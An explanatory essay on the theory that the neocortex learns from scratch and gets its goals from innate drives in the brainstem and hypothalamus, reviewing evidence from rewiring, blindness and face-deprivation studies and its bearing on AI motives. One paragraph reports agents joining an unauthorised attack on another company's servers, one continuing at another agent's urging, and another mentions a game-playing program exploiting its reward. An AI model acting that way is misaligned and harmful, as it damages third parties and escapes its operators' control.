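# The neocortex as a general-purpose learner steered by innate drives, and what this suggests for motivation in AI

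## What is the proposal, and what does it claim?

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Mammals use it to perceive and plan movements, and humans also use it for language and reasoning. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think the neocortex is a general learning system with no goals of its own. They think the goals come from much smaller structures underneath, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which produce hunger, pain and sexual desire and so direct the learning system toward survival and reproduction. The theory is primarily about animals, but it interests people who think about the motives of future machines because an engineer who copied the learning system would have to decide what, if anything, should replace hunger and pain.

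### The parts of the brain involved

The human neocortex covers the top and sides of the brain. It is about 2.5 millimetres thick and, with its folds smoothed out, about the size of a large dinner napkin. Estimates of its share of the brain depend on which parts they include. *Major Structures and Functions of the Brain*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, gives about 80 percent of brain volume for the cerebral cortex and its supporting structures. The cerebral cortex is the neocortex plus some regions with fewer layers, such as the hippocampus, which animals need to remember places and events. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*, a book review, gives about 70 percent for the neocortex alone.

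Several smaller structures lie beneath the sheet. The striatum, deep inside each hemisphere, receives input from nearly the whole cortex and helps to choose actions. The pallidum, beside it, receives its output. The amygdala, a roughly almond-shaped cluster of cells inside the temporal lobe, plays a large part in fear. The thalamus, near the centre, passes signals to the cortex and between cortical areas. The cerebellum, at the back, makes up about a tenth of the adult brain and helps to coordinate movement.

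The hypothalamus, a few grams of tissue at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and swallowing and contains its own visual and motor circuits.

### Squirrels and people

In the most developed version of the proposal, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning systems but learn to do different things mainly because different signals train those systems. In his account, a human's brainstem sends a reward when the person gains status, and a squirrel's sends one when it buries a nut. Each animal gets better at whatever earns its reward, so humans will work for years to gain status and squirrels bury nuts in the autumn. Adam Marblestone, who retells the argument in Asterisk, adds that beavers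 might get a reward for picking up sticks.

Byrnes offers the example as a simplification. A squirrel might equally bury nuts through an innate motor routine, without reward or learning. This is compatible with the proposal, in which the lower structures have their own reflexes and also train the cortex.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he assigns more than 90 percent of human brain volume to the learning subsystem, which consists of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. A part belongs to the learning subsystem if it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within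 the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights learns from scratch, and so does an empty flash drive, in the sense that nobody can get useful information out of it before putting some in.

Learning from scratch is a weaker condition than being a blank slate in the popular sense. A part that learns from scratch can still have innate learning rules, an innate large-scale wiring plan and innate settings, such as ones that make learning faster in some regions or at some ages. It also doesn't have to learn from its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem has an inborn standard for good song but no instructions for producing it. The bird could learn to meet the standard by trial and error. Its learning system would start out useless, but people would still call the finished song instinctive.

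### Reward, value and planning in a chess program

The proposal borrows its vocabulary from machine learning, most of which can be explained with a chess program. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that led to reward. Its reward function, the rule that scores a situation for training, is only +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, yet everything subtle in its play developed from that rule.

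The reward arrives only when the game ends, which is little help on move twelve. The program therefore learns a value function, an estimate of the reward that will follow from a given position. Suppose that from some position it wins 60 games in a hundred, draws 30 and loses 10. With a draw worth nothing, the value of the position is

0.6 × (+1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5.

If the opponent then blunders and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference of +0.4 is a reward prediction error. Many reinforcement learners use such errors to correct their earlier estimates before the game ends.

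A program that has a model of the game can also plan. It can try out moves on an internal board, look at the positions they lead to, and choose the line with the highest value. Programmers call this approach model-based. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, but a program could also learn them through self-supervised learning. It would predict the next board from the current board and the chosen move, then adjust itself when the prediction was wrong. This requires no reward or human labels.

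If the reward function is changed to give +1 for being checkmated, and the rest of the code stays the same, the same program will learn to expose its king and throw away its queen. If it gets +1 for every captured pawn, it will chase pawns while its position collapses. The predictive model could be much the same whether the program is rewarded for winning, losing or capturing pawns, since a bishop moves diagonally in all three games, but the values would be quite different. The separation between model and values is limited, however, because reward also affects what the program learns about the game. A program rewarded for losing reaches positions that one rewarded for winning never reaches, and it becomes expert in those.

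On this account, the cortex learns to predict through something like self-supervised learning, the learning subsystem also learns to estimate value, and the steering subsystem supplies the reward. Byrnes uses "innate drive" to mean a genetically specified source of reward or aversion, such as hunger or pain, whereas wanting to get out of debt is a learned goal, because genes don't specify the concept of debt. A person forms that goal from innate drives and a great deal of knowledge.

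A reward for survival would be of little use to an animal, because the animal would be dead by the time the signal came. Evolution therefore had to supply rewards for intermediate goals, as Marblestone points out in Asterisk. These include food and warmth, as well as play and exploration, which are less obvious because they help the animal only later, through the skills they build.

### Three claims that can come apart

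People often accept or reject this picture whole. It contains at least three claims:

1. The neocortex is a general learner.
2. Its goals come from outside it.
3. A machine built on the same plan would get its motives from whatever its makers put in the steering role.

The rival to the claim about learning is evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. They describe the mind as a large collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved for one problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, takes nearly the opposite position, that all significant mental algorithms are learned and the genes specify only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Byrnes is harder to place between these positions, because his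 definition of learning from scratch would allow fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex. He also believes in cortical uniformity, the idea that all regions run largely the same algorithm, but his claim about learning from scratch could be true even if uniformity is false.

The claim about goals could be true even if the modular view of the neocortex were correct, because specialised tools can lack drives just as a general one can. Byrnes's preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* states a strong form of the claim, that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hawkins, in the book reviewed above, puts the drives in an "old brain" beneath the neocortex, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him as writing that the neocortex lets people devote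 their lives to mathematics or poetry against the old brain's urging. If the neocortex has no goals, the poet's motive for defying one drive has to come, at least indirectly, from another drive, perhaps curiosity or the wish for admiration. To refute the claim, someone would need to show a motive that starts in the neocortex.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest that neurons in a brain area could locally evaluate how well they model their own inputs, and improve accordingly. This training signal would make the area better at prediction, but it would not be enough to make the animal seek out predictable places, which depends on reward and choice.

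In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly separates knowledge from motive. He says a system knows that an action is harmful if some internal state represents that fact, and cares if the fact changes what the system does. His example is a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unprompted attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but continued after another agent urged it to. Zador bases his remedy on animals, in which a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

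The claim about machines is conditional, so the success of machines with other designs can make it irrelevant but can't refute it. Byrnes expects that large language models will not reach general intelligence and that developers will converge on something closer to the brain. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the proposal, concedes in Asterisk that if sufficiently large language models are enough, this model of the brain is of little use to AI safety.

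Byrnes writes that the source code of a machine that does follow the plan would have a "reward function slot", which programmers could fill however they like. But the machine may not end up with the motives they intended. Chen and Macosko describe a program trained to play a boat-racing game that learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more than finishing the race. Although Hawkins and Byrnes agree on much of the neuroscience, Hawkins draws a reassuring conclusion from the separation of goals and intelligence, and Byrnes draws an alarming one.

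### Where the idea came from

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist, proposed in 1978 that all areas of the neocortex share one basic circuit and differ mainly in their connections. Hawkins popularized the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004) and returned to it in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which has one chapter on Mountcastle and another on the division between old brain and new. Cannell connected the idea to deep learning in 2015 and credits *On Intelligence* with spreading it among AI researchers. In 2016 Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason to assume that a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would learn what humans need to know in the order they need it. They proposed that evolution had shaped many different cost functions (scores that learning reduces) to train different brain areas at different ages. Byrnes published his series in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In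 February 2026 Chen and Macosko applied his two subsystems to new catalogues of the brain's cell types, in a review article that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the subsystem concept and Marblestone for conversations, and Marblestone's essay largely explains Byrnes's ideas. Because they did not reach the view independently, their agreement adds little evidence for it, although the cell catalogues themselves may add more.

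### Where the line falls

The authors also disagree about which structures belong on which side.

| Structure | Hawkins | Byrnes | Chen and Macosko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | New brain | Learning | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Old brain | Learning | Learning |
| Striatum | Old brain | Learning | Learning |
| Amygdala | Old brain | Learning | Not listed |
| Cerebellum | Old brain | Learning | Learning |
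| Thalamus | Old brain | Mixed | Not listed |
| Pallidum | Old brain | Parts in steering | Steering |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Old brain | Steering | Steering |

Hawkins sorts brain structures by their supposed age and puts everything except the neocortex in the old brain. The other two columns are sorted by function, and their authors reject the idea of a new brain on top of an old one. Their disagreement over the pallidum is minor. The amygdala and striatum matter more, because both are deeply involved in motivation and both plainly learn. Cannell, who does not divide the brain in two, compares the amygdala and the reward structures around it to a value function that relies on learning but needs some innate starting version. For instance, an infant has basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes from birth, and experience builds on them.

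The claim that goals come from outside the neocortex differs from the claim that they come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. If damage to the striatum left an animal without motivation, that would fit Hawkins's division, because the striatum is outside the neocortex. On Byrnes's division, the animal would have lost learned estimates of value, but its innate drives might be intact. An engineer who copied only the neocortex, as Hawkins recommends, would leave out both the drives and the learned estimates.

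## Is the neocortex one general-purpose learner?

The phrase "one general-purpose learner" combines two claims. The first, cortical uniformity, is that different patches of cortex run much the same algorithm. The second, learning from scratch, is that a patch is useless at the start of life and becomes useful later through learning.

Uniformity and learning from scratch don't entail each other. Identical computers with different files already on their disks would be uniform, but useful as soon as they were switched on. Byrnes imagines the opposite case, a cortex with fifty thousand different learning algorithms that all start out empty. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he nevertheless argues that anyone who believes in uniformity should probably believe in learning from scratch too. Different regions of the adult cortex handle vision, movement and language. If they all run one algorithm,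 learning from different inputs would explain how they came to do different jobs, and Byrnes can't see what else would.

A uniform cortex could still contain innate information, just as computers with identical hardware can store different files. Some researchers use the term "evolutionary pretraining" for the idea that evolution has already adjusted the connections of the cortex, much as engineers train a neural network on one task before it is adapted to another. Uniformity therefore makes learning from scratch more plausible but doesn't prove it.

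### Shared layers and doubtful columns

Mountcastle argued for uniformity from anatomy. Nearly all of the neocortex has six layers of cells, with similar cell types and similar wiring between the layers, whether the region handles touch, sight or planning. He inferred that the regions also process their inputs in similar ways, and that a region is visual because signals from the eyes arrive there. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, agrees that the wiring of visual cortex closely resembles that of auditory cortex, although each has its peculiarities.

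Mountcastle also had a candidate for the repeating unit, a vertical group of cells called the cortical column. When he recorded from single cells in the touch area of a cat's cortex, he found that cells stacked above one another responded to similar stimuli. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, traces how he came to regard the column as an "elementary unit of organization" for the entire cortex. Much of the later support comes from the visual cortex of monkeys and apes. *Columnar connectome* describes columns less than a millimetre wide, each with tens of thousands of neurons that differ from one another but respond most strongly to the same kind of stimulus.

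Fifty years after the discovery, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and reached "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They relied partly on comparisons between species. Many mammals have ocular dominance columns, alternating patches of visual cortex that receive input mainly from one eye or the other. But according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*, tree shrews have none, and in squirrel monkeys the columns vary considerably between animals and even within one. Purves and colleagues went further and argued that columns are an accidental result of how synapses form. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections* quotes their argument, though the paper itself is about a theory of what columns do.

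Columns also lack visible edges. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper that asks whether scientists should retire the term, explains that cells' responses in touch cortex shift abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no boundaries there. Mountcastle knew this and proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose cells would connect more strongly up and down than sideways. Better methods did not support his proposal. In one set of measurements from cat visual cortex, 90 percent of synapses were with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn.

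These findings are a problem for theories that need a separate, repeated processor, but they are weaker evidence against a uniform cortex. A sheet of cortex could perform the same operation everywhere without having columns, just as a blur filter does the same thing to every part of a photograph without cutting it into squares.

Differences between regions are a more direct objection. Some parts of the wider cortex have three layers, and primate visual cortex has more than six. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared gene activity in cells from eight areas of the human neocortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in every area, but the proportions of excitatory cells varied a good deal. Primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, was the most distinctive, with an enlarged layer 4 and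 some specialised inhibitory cells.

Both sides can use this result. The shared classes suggest a common circuit, and the varying proportions suggest that evolution adapted it to different tasks. Byrnes treats such differences as settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex shades into six-layered cortex through intermediate forms, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms, since a program halfway between two unrelated programs usually does nothing useful. This is suggestive, but a gradual change in anatomy can still produce a sharp change in function.

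In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean doubted that a single canonical circuit would explain the cortex. They proposed that the cortex has a varied set of elementary operations, which different regions combine in different ways. Hawkins, often cited as the strictest believer in uniformity, doesn't claim that all regions are identical. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he writes that the issue is how much the regions have in common, which he says is a huge amount. The dispute is therefore about degree, and cell counts can't settle it because nobody yet knows which differences between cells change the computation.

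### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Experiments that change a region's inputs test uniformity more directly. If the auditory cortex processes sound only because it receives input from the ears, it should learn to process sight when its input comes from the eyes instead.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tried this in ferrets. On the first day after birth, they redirected nerve fibres from the retina into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex, and left the cortex itself untouched. As adults, the animals had visual responses in their auditory cortex. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found an orderly map of the retina there (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). This was surprising because the auditory cortex normally maps the cochlea, in effect a line from low to high pitch, whereas the retina is a two-dimensional surface. Sharma, Angelucci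 and Sur also found groups of cells that preferred lines at a particular angle, which are typical of visual cortex (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000).

In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets could use the map in their rewired cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go one way when they saw a light with the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. If the signal counted as a sound because it arrived in auditory cortex, the ferrets should have gone to the sound side. They went to the light side, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains.

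The ferrets' behaviour supports the conclusion that the rest of the brain grouped the output of the rewired cortex with light and not with sound. Mind Hacks goes further than this evidence and concludes that the animals experienced the signal as visual. To check which tissue was responsible, the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, and the ferrets still detected lights about as well as before. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped responding to lights on that side but still responded to sounds. Other researchers have done similar surgery on hamsters, which could use the artificial pathway for visual tasks when the usual one was missing.

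Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but reject the usual interpretation. They use "reorganisation" only when an area gets a new input, performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and uses that computation in behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex did get a new input, and its cells tuned to angles may count as a new computation. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require sensitivity to angles, so the experiment doesn't show that they used the new computation. Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input.

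This criticism weakens the idea that cortex can take on any function more than the idea that cortex is uniform. An operation that works equally well on sound and light is roughly what we would expect if Mountcastle's argument is right. Von Melchner and colleagues had suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", and Makin and Krakauer quote the sentence with approval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two primary sensory areas are alike, but much weaker evidence about regions used for language or planning, which no one has rewired in this way.

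### Reading Braille with the visual cortex

Blindness provides a similar test in people, without surgery. Sadato and colleagues (1996) scanned blind people while they read Braille, a script of raised dots, and found activity in the primary visual cortex. The activity could have been a side effect, so Cohen and colleagues (1997) briefly disrupted the back of the brain with magnetic pulses while people read by touch. The pulses caused more errors in people who had been blind from an early age. In sighted people, they impaired vision but did not increase errors in reading raised letters by touch. The blind readers' visual cortex was evidently helping them to read.

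The standard explanation is that the region lost its input from the eyes and learned to process touch and language. Makin and Krakauer argue that much of the cortex already receives more than one sense, even in sighted people, and that blindness strengthens these existing connections. They describe a mouse experiment in which such strengthening looked like a takeover by neighbouring cortex. Each of a mouse's whiskers has its own small patch of touch cortex. After a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, the researchers found no increase in the number of cells in neighbouring patches that responded to that whisker. Some cells there had responded to it before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

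The mouse had a normal brain before its stroke, so the case is weak evidence about a child who has never seen. Makin and Krakauer nevertheless conclude that a cortical area can't take on an unrelated function at any age, even early in development, because the inherited layout of the cortex limits what each area can do. But that layout could consist mostly of connections. If visual cortex can help with Braille because some fibres carrying touch already reach it, then its inputs determine its function, as uniformity implies, and genes limit the range of inputs.

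This evidence fits a limited form of uniformity, in which the regions of the neocortex share a family of circuits and probably much of their learning machinery, but inherit different cell proportions and connections. The evidence is best for the primary sensory areas. The experiments fall well short of showing that any region could do any other region's work if it got the right signals.

### How much wiring can a genome specify?

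People often defend learning from scratch by saying that the genome is too small to contain the wiring of a brain. Zador works out the numbers. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10³ connections per neuron, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To name one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. With four possible letters, each carries at most 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. That is too small by a factor of roughly 600,000 to list every connection in the brain, and Zador rounds this factor up to at least a million. Both figures assume that the genome does nothing except wire the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A list of those connections would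 take around 7 kilobytes, which would fit in the worm's genome, and worms of one inbred strain do have nearly the same wiring.

Human genes can't list every connection in the brain, but they can specify rules for making connections, so what they don't list needn't come from experience. In Zador's simplest example, every neuron in a grid connects to its four nearest neighbours, and that one short rule can wire any number of neurons. Rules can also produce useful behaviour without practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Colts walk within hours of birth. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, whereas people usually take the size of the genome to prove that behaviour must be mostly learned.

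He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Evolution favours learning only when it eventually leads to better performance, or when the world changes faster than innate behaviour can evolve. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are.

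Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. Brainstem circuits could let a colt walk or a mouse dig while the animal's cortex is still useless. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. So innate behaviour is evidence against the cortex learning from scratch only if the cortex produces that behaviour.

The arithmetic supports uniformity more clearly. A small genome has to reuse its rules, which favours repeated circuits over thousands of separately designed ones. Zador draws this conclusion himself and connects it with the similarity between visual and auditory cortex. He also suspects that the limit is useful, since some fish and amphibians have much larger genomes than humans do, and rules that have to fit in a small genome may be more general. But the arithmetic doesn't settle whether the cortex learns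 from scratch, because a gigabyte can't describe 10¹⁴ connections one by one but has plenty of room for a crude face detector or an aversion to snakes.

### The case for a cortex that starts empty

Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence for learning from scratch, including the uniformity of the cortex and the behaviour of newborns. If the cortex is useless before it learns, anything useful a newborn does without learning must come from elsewhere. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think studies of early childhood often credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

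This evidence is hard to use. A researcher first has to show that the infant does what it seems to do. Textbooks long reported that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but infants also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. The researcher then has to rule out learning, which is difficult because a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and Byrnes allows that some learning happens in the womb. A cortex that doesn't yet control movement might also contain innate perceptual circuits that can't affect behaviour. It would then be useless to the newborn, as Byrnes claims, even though those circuits weren't learned.

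His most original argument concerns tiny neurons called granule cells. In several parts of the brain, a modest number of incoming signals spreads out over many more granule cells, each of which combines a few of the signals. Many combinations are worthless, but a few are informative, and later stages can learn to rely on those. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because two similar inputs activate quite different sets of cells.

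Byrnes believes that each granule cell connects to a random selection of nearby signals. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of these cells, too many for the genome to wire individually, and fruit flies with identical genes differ in the equivalent connections. If the connections are random, the genome can't specify in advance how the next stage should interpret them. The next stage has to learn what each cell's activity means, even if innate knowledge would have been an advantage.

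The argument works best for the cerebellum and the fly. For the neocortex, it depends on layer 4, the main input layer, which has granule cells in many areas. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that nearby cells in layer 4 respond to similar things because sensory cortex contains orderly maps, so the signals from a handful of neighbours are roughly predictable even if they are wired up at random. The commenter added that the connections from layer 4 to the layers above it are not random anyway. If this is right, evolution could partly prepare the neocortex in advance.

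Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from a fourth consideration, the overall success of the hypothesis. For years he has assumed learning from scratch and tried to explain facts about psychology and the brain. He expected to reach a dead end if the assumption was false, and he hasn't reached one. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself, and a learning algorithm that nobody has specified can be made to fit many facts.

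### Activity before the eyes open

Sensory cortex is organised before sensory experience begins. The commenter who questioned the argument from layer 4 pointed out that when experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut from birth, its visual cortex still contains cells tuned to lines at particular angles, and its inputs are still sorted by eye. If genes alone produce this tuning, part of the neocortex has useful knowledge from birth that the visual world contains edges.

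Another possible source is the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina, without any light, before the eyes open. These retinal waves excite neighbouring cells together, as a moving edge would. Byrnes suggests they may serve as artificial training data, so that the cortex learns about edges before the animal sees any. The commenter reports that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. In one strain of mutant mice, the waves occur but neighbouring cells fire together less consistently, and the mice fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes.

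That fits Byrnes's suggestion, but it also makes his hypothesis harder to test. The tuning counts as learned, because activity shaped the connections within the animal's lifetime. But the retina generates the waves under genetic control, so evolution has in effect determined what is learned. Someone who believes in evolved modules could accept all of these facts and still call the tuning innate.

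Some early neural activity doesn't even need a retina. Van der Molen and colleagues (2025), in *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids*, recorded from small balls of human brain tissue, grown from stem cells, that had never received a sensory signal. Groups of neurons fired in repeating sequences. Similar sequences appeared in slices of touch cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures of separated cells, so they seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself.

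A repeating sequence may be raw material that the brain later attaches to experiences, which would make it part of the learning machinery. It would count as innate content only if it helped the animal with some particular feature of its surroundings before any learning took place, and experiments on tissue in a dish can't show that. The organoids are evidence against a cortex with no initial structure, which Byrnes never proposed.

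### Faces

Face recognition is one of the best examples supporting evolved modularity, Cosmides and Tooby's view of the mind as a set of specialised programs. Faces matter to every social primate. People have a small region on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds much more to faces than to other objects, and damage to it can permanently impair face recognition. Monkeys have several similar regions, called face patches, in the part of the cortex that identifies objects.

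A specialised region in an adult brain doesn't prove that the specialisation is innate. Literate people have a region that responds to written words, and writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared one. Young monkeys that spend months learning arbitrary symbols also develop regions for symbols. Only experiments on development can show how a region became specialised.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) compared three macaques raised without seeing faces to four raised normally. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they fed, handled or played with the face-deprived infants, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. These infants had toys, moving furry surrogates and several play sessions a day, so they did not lack stimulation or company.

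All the normal monkeys had stable face patches by about 200 days of age, but the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses to faces or none. To measure consistency, the team compared maps of face responses from different scanning sessions, after removing the points that responded specifically to objects. The average correlation between maps was 0.72 in the normal animals and 0.02 in the deprived ones. Yet the deprived monkeys had normal regions for bodies and scenes, and a normal map of the visual field. Their hand regions were larger, averaging 311 responsive points against 202 in the normal animals. When they saw pictures containing both hands and faces, they looked more at the hands, while all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces.

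Arcaro and colleagues explain the results without assuming an inborn idea of a face. The object-recognition cortex has a map of the visual field from birth. Normal infants learn that faces are worth looking at and look straight at them. Faces therefore keep stimulating the part of the map for the centre of vision, and face patches develop there. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field, so scene regions develop in the part for the edges. The patches appear in the same places in every monkey because every monkey has the same map and similar habits of looking. In *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue more generally that face processing develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex.

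A defender of innate face regions could answer that the deprived monkeys were born with them and lost them through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face-selective regions at birth, and that an innate region that disappears without experience is hard to distinguish from a learned one. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since brains can lose innate connections they don't use. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that face patches emerged gradually in infant monkeys scanned from ten days of age. In humans, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* found face responses near the location of the adult face area in even the youngest infants in its sample, although babies have already seen many faces by the time they can be scanned.

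The timing of learning appears to be partly innate. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review from the same group, reports that when the deprived monkeys later lived among faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. One explanation is a sensitive period, after which the region learns more slowly.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with these results. Yoichi Sugita raised Japanese macaques for months without letting them see faces, and *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, reports that they still preferred faces when they finally saw some. Arcaro and colleagues dispute this because, although the deprived animals looked at faces more than objects on average, the difference was statistically significant only in normal animals. But with so few monkeys, a non-significant preference isn't evidence that there was no preference. A preference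 for looking at faces could also begin in the brainstem, in which case it would be weak evidence about the cortex.

The other important evidence comes from *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues, 2020), which describes brain scans of 15 people who reported being blind since birth. During the scans, they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. The usual face area responded more to the faces than to the other objects, about as strongly as it did in sighted people who felt the same models.

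The team used the blind participants to test three explanations of why the face area is always in the same place. These participants had received no signals from the centre of the retina, so the explanation that Arcaro and colleagues favour can't be complete, at least in humans. The area also responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes, which is evidence against the second explanation, that it prefers curved shapes. The third explanation was that the area's long-range connections determine what it does. To test this, the researchers measured how activity in the area rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain, and trained a computer model to predict the location of face responses from this pattern. A model trained on sighted people made accurate predictions for blind people, and the reverse also worked. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior author, told MIT News, in *Face-specific brain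 area responds to faces even in people born blind*, that connections present at birth may help to determine what the region becomes. The scans can't confirm this, because the participants were adults and experience might have shaped their connections too.

Two other teams got compatible results using sound. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) found that natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects produced distinct patterns in the high-level visual cortex of 14 people born blind. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained blind adults to recognise faces from images converted into sound. After training, the face area responded more strongly to the trained faces than to other images. But the effect may not be equally reliable in everyone. In a separate study of 74 people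 who felt carved faces, the response was highly consistent in those who went blind early in life but much less so in those blind from birth.

The monkey and human results can be reconciled if a region becomes selective for faces through experience of faces, by whatever sense, and its connections determine where this happens. The monkeys could see but had no experience of faces, whereas the blind people had touched their own faces and those of people close to them, and had heard voices all their lives. Neither result shows an inborn representation of a face. Evidence for one would be a face-selective region in an animal that had never encountered a face through any sense. The study with masked keepers came closest to this test and found no such region.

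Even that discovery might be ambiguous. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network after removing every picture that contained a face. It could still tell faces apart, and some of its units responded selectively to faces, though less exclusively than usual. Nobody had built a face detector into the network, so features learned from other objects were enough to separate faces from other things.

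### Innate architecture and innate content

The face experiments suggest a distinction between the information a region holds and how it is set up to learn. Learning from scratch, as Byrnes uses the term, allows for innate learning rules, large-scale wiring, settings, and rules for turning input into output. It excludes connections that do something useful for the animal before any learning.

Artificial networks show how much an innate bias toward certain patterns can help a learner that has no innate knowledge of them. Suppose a network has to find edges in pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. If each unit receives the whole picture, it has 10,000 weights to learn. In a convolutional network, which engineers designed for images, a unit might receive only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and use the same 25 weights at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together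 and that an edge looks the same wherever it is. The network will need far fewer examples to learn, but if its 25 weights start out random, it can't detect edges before training.

In principle, a network could meet the definition of learning from scratch even if its knowledge were innate. The commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a learning rule whose first step is to set every weight to its adult value. The network would technically start out useless and then learn, but all its knowledge would have come from the rule. Real brains may blur the distinction in a milder way. They grow and prune connections while spontaneous activity is already changing the connections' strength, so there may be no point at which the initial state is complete and learning begins. It is more useful to ask how much of a circuit's final content came from the genes and how much depended on the signals it happened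 to receive.

By that standard, the strictest form of learning from scratch, in which the whole neocortex starts from the equivalent of random weights, doesn't have good support. The early visual cortex has useful tuning before the animal first sees, which fits the hypothesis only if the retina's spontaneous waves of activity count as training input. A weaker form has much better support. In this form, genes lay out the main connections, set when each region learns fastest, and may supply simple features such as edges, while knowledge of particular kinds of things, including faces, comes from experience. This implies less evolved modularity than the idea's founders claimed, but more than a uniform blank slate would allow, because innate connections can lead each normal infant to develop the same specialised regions in the same places.

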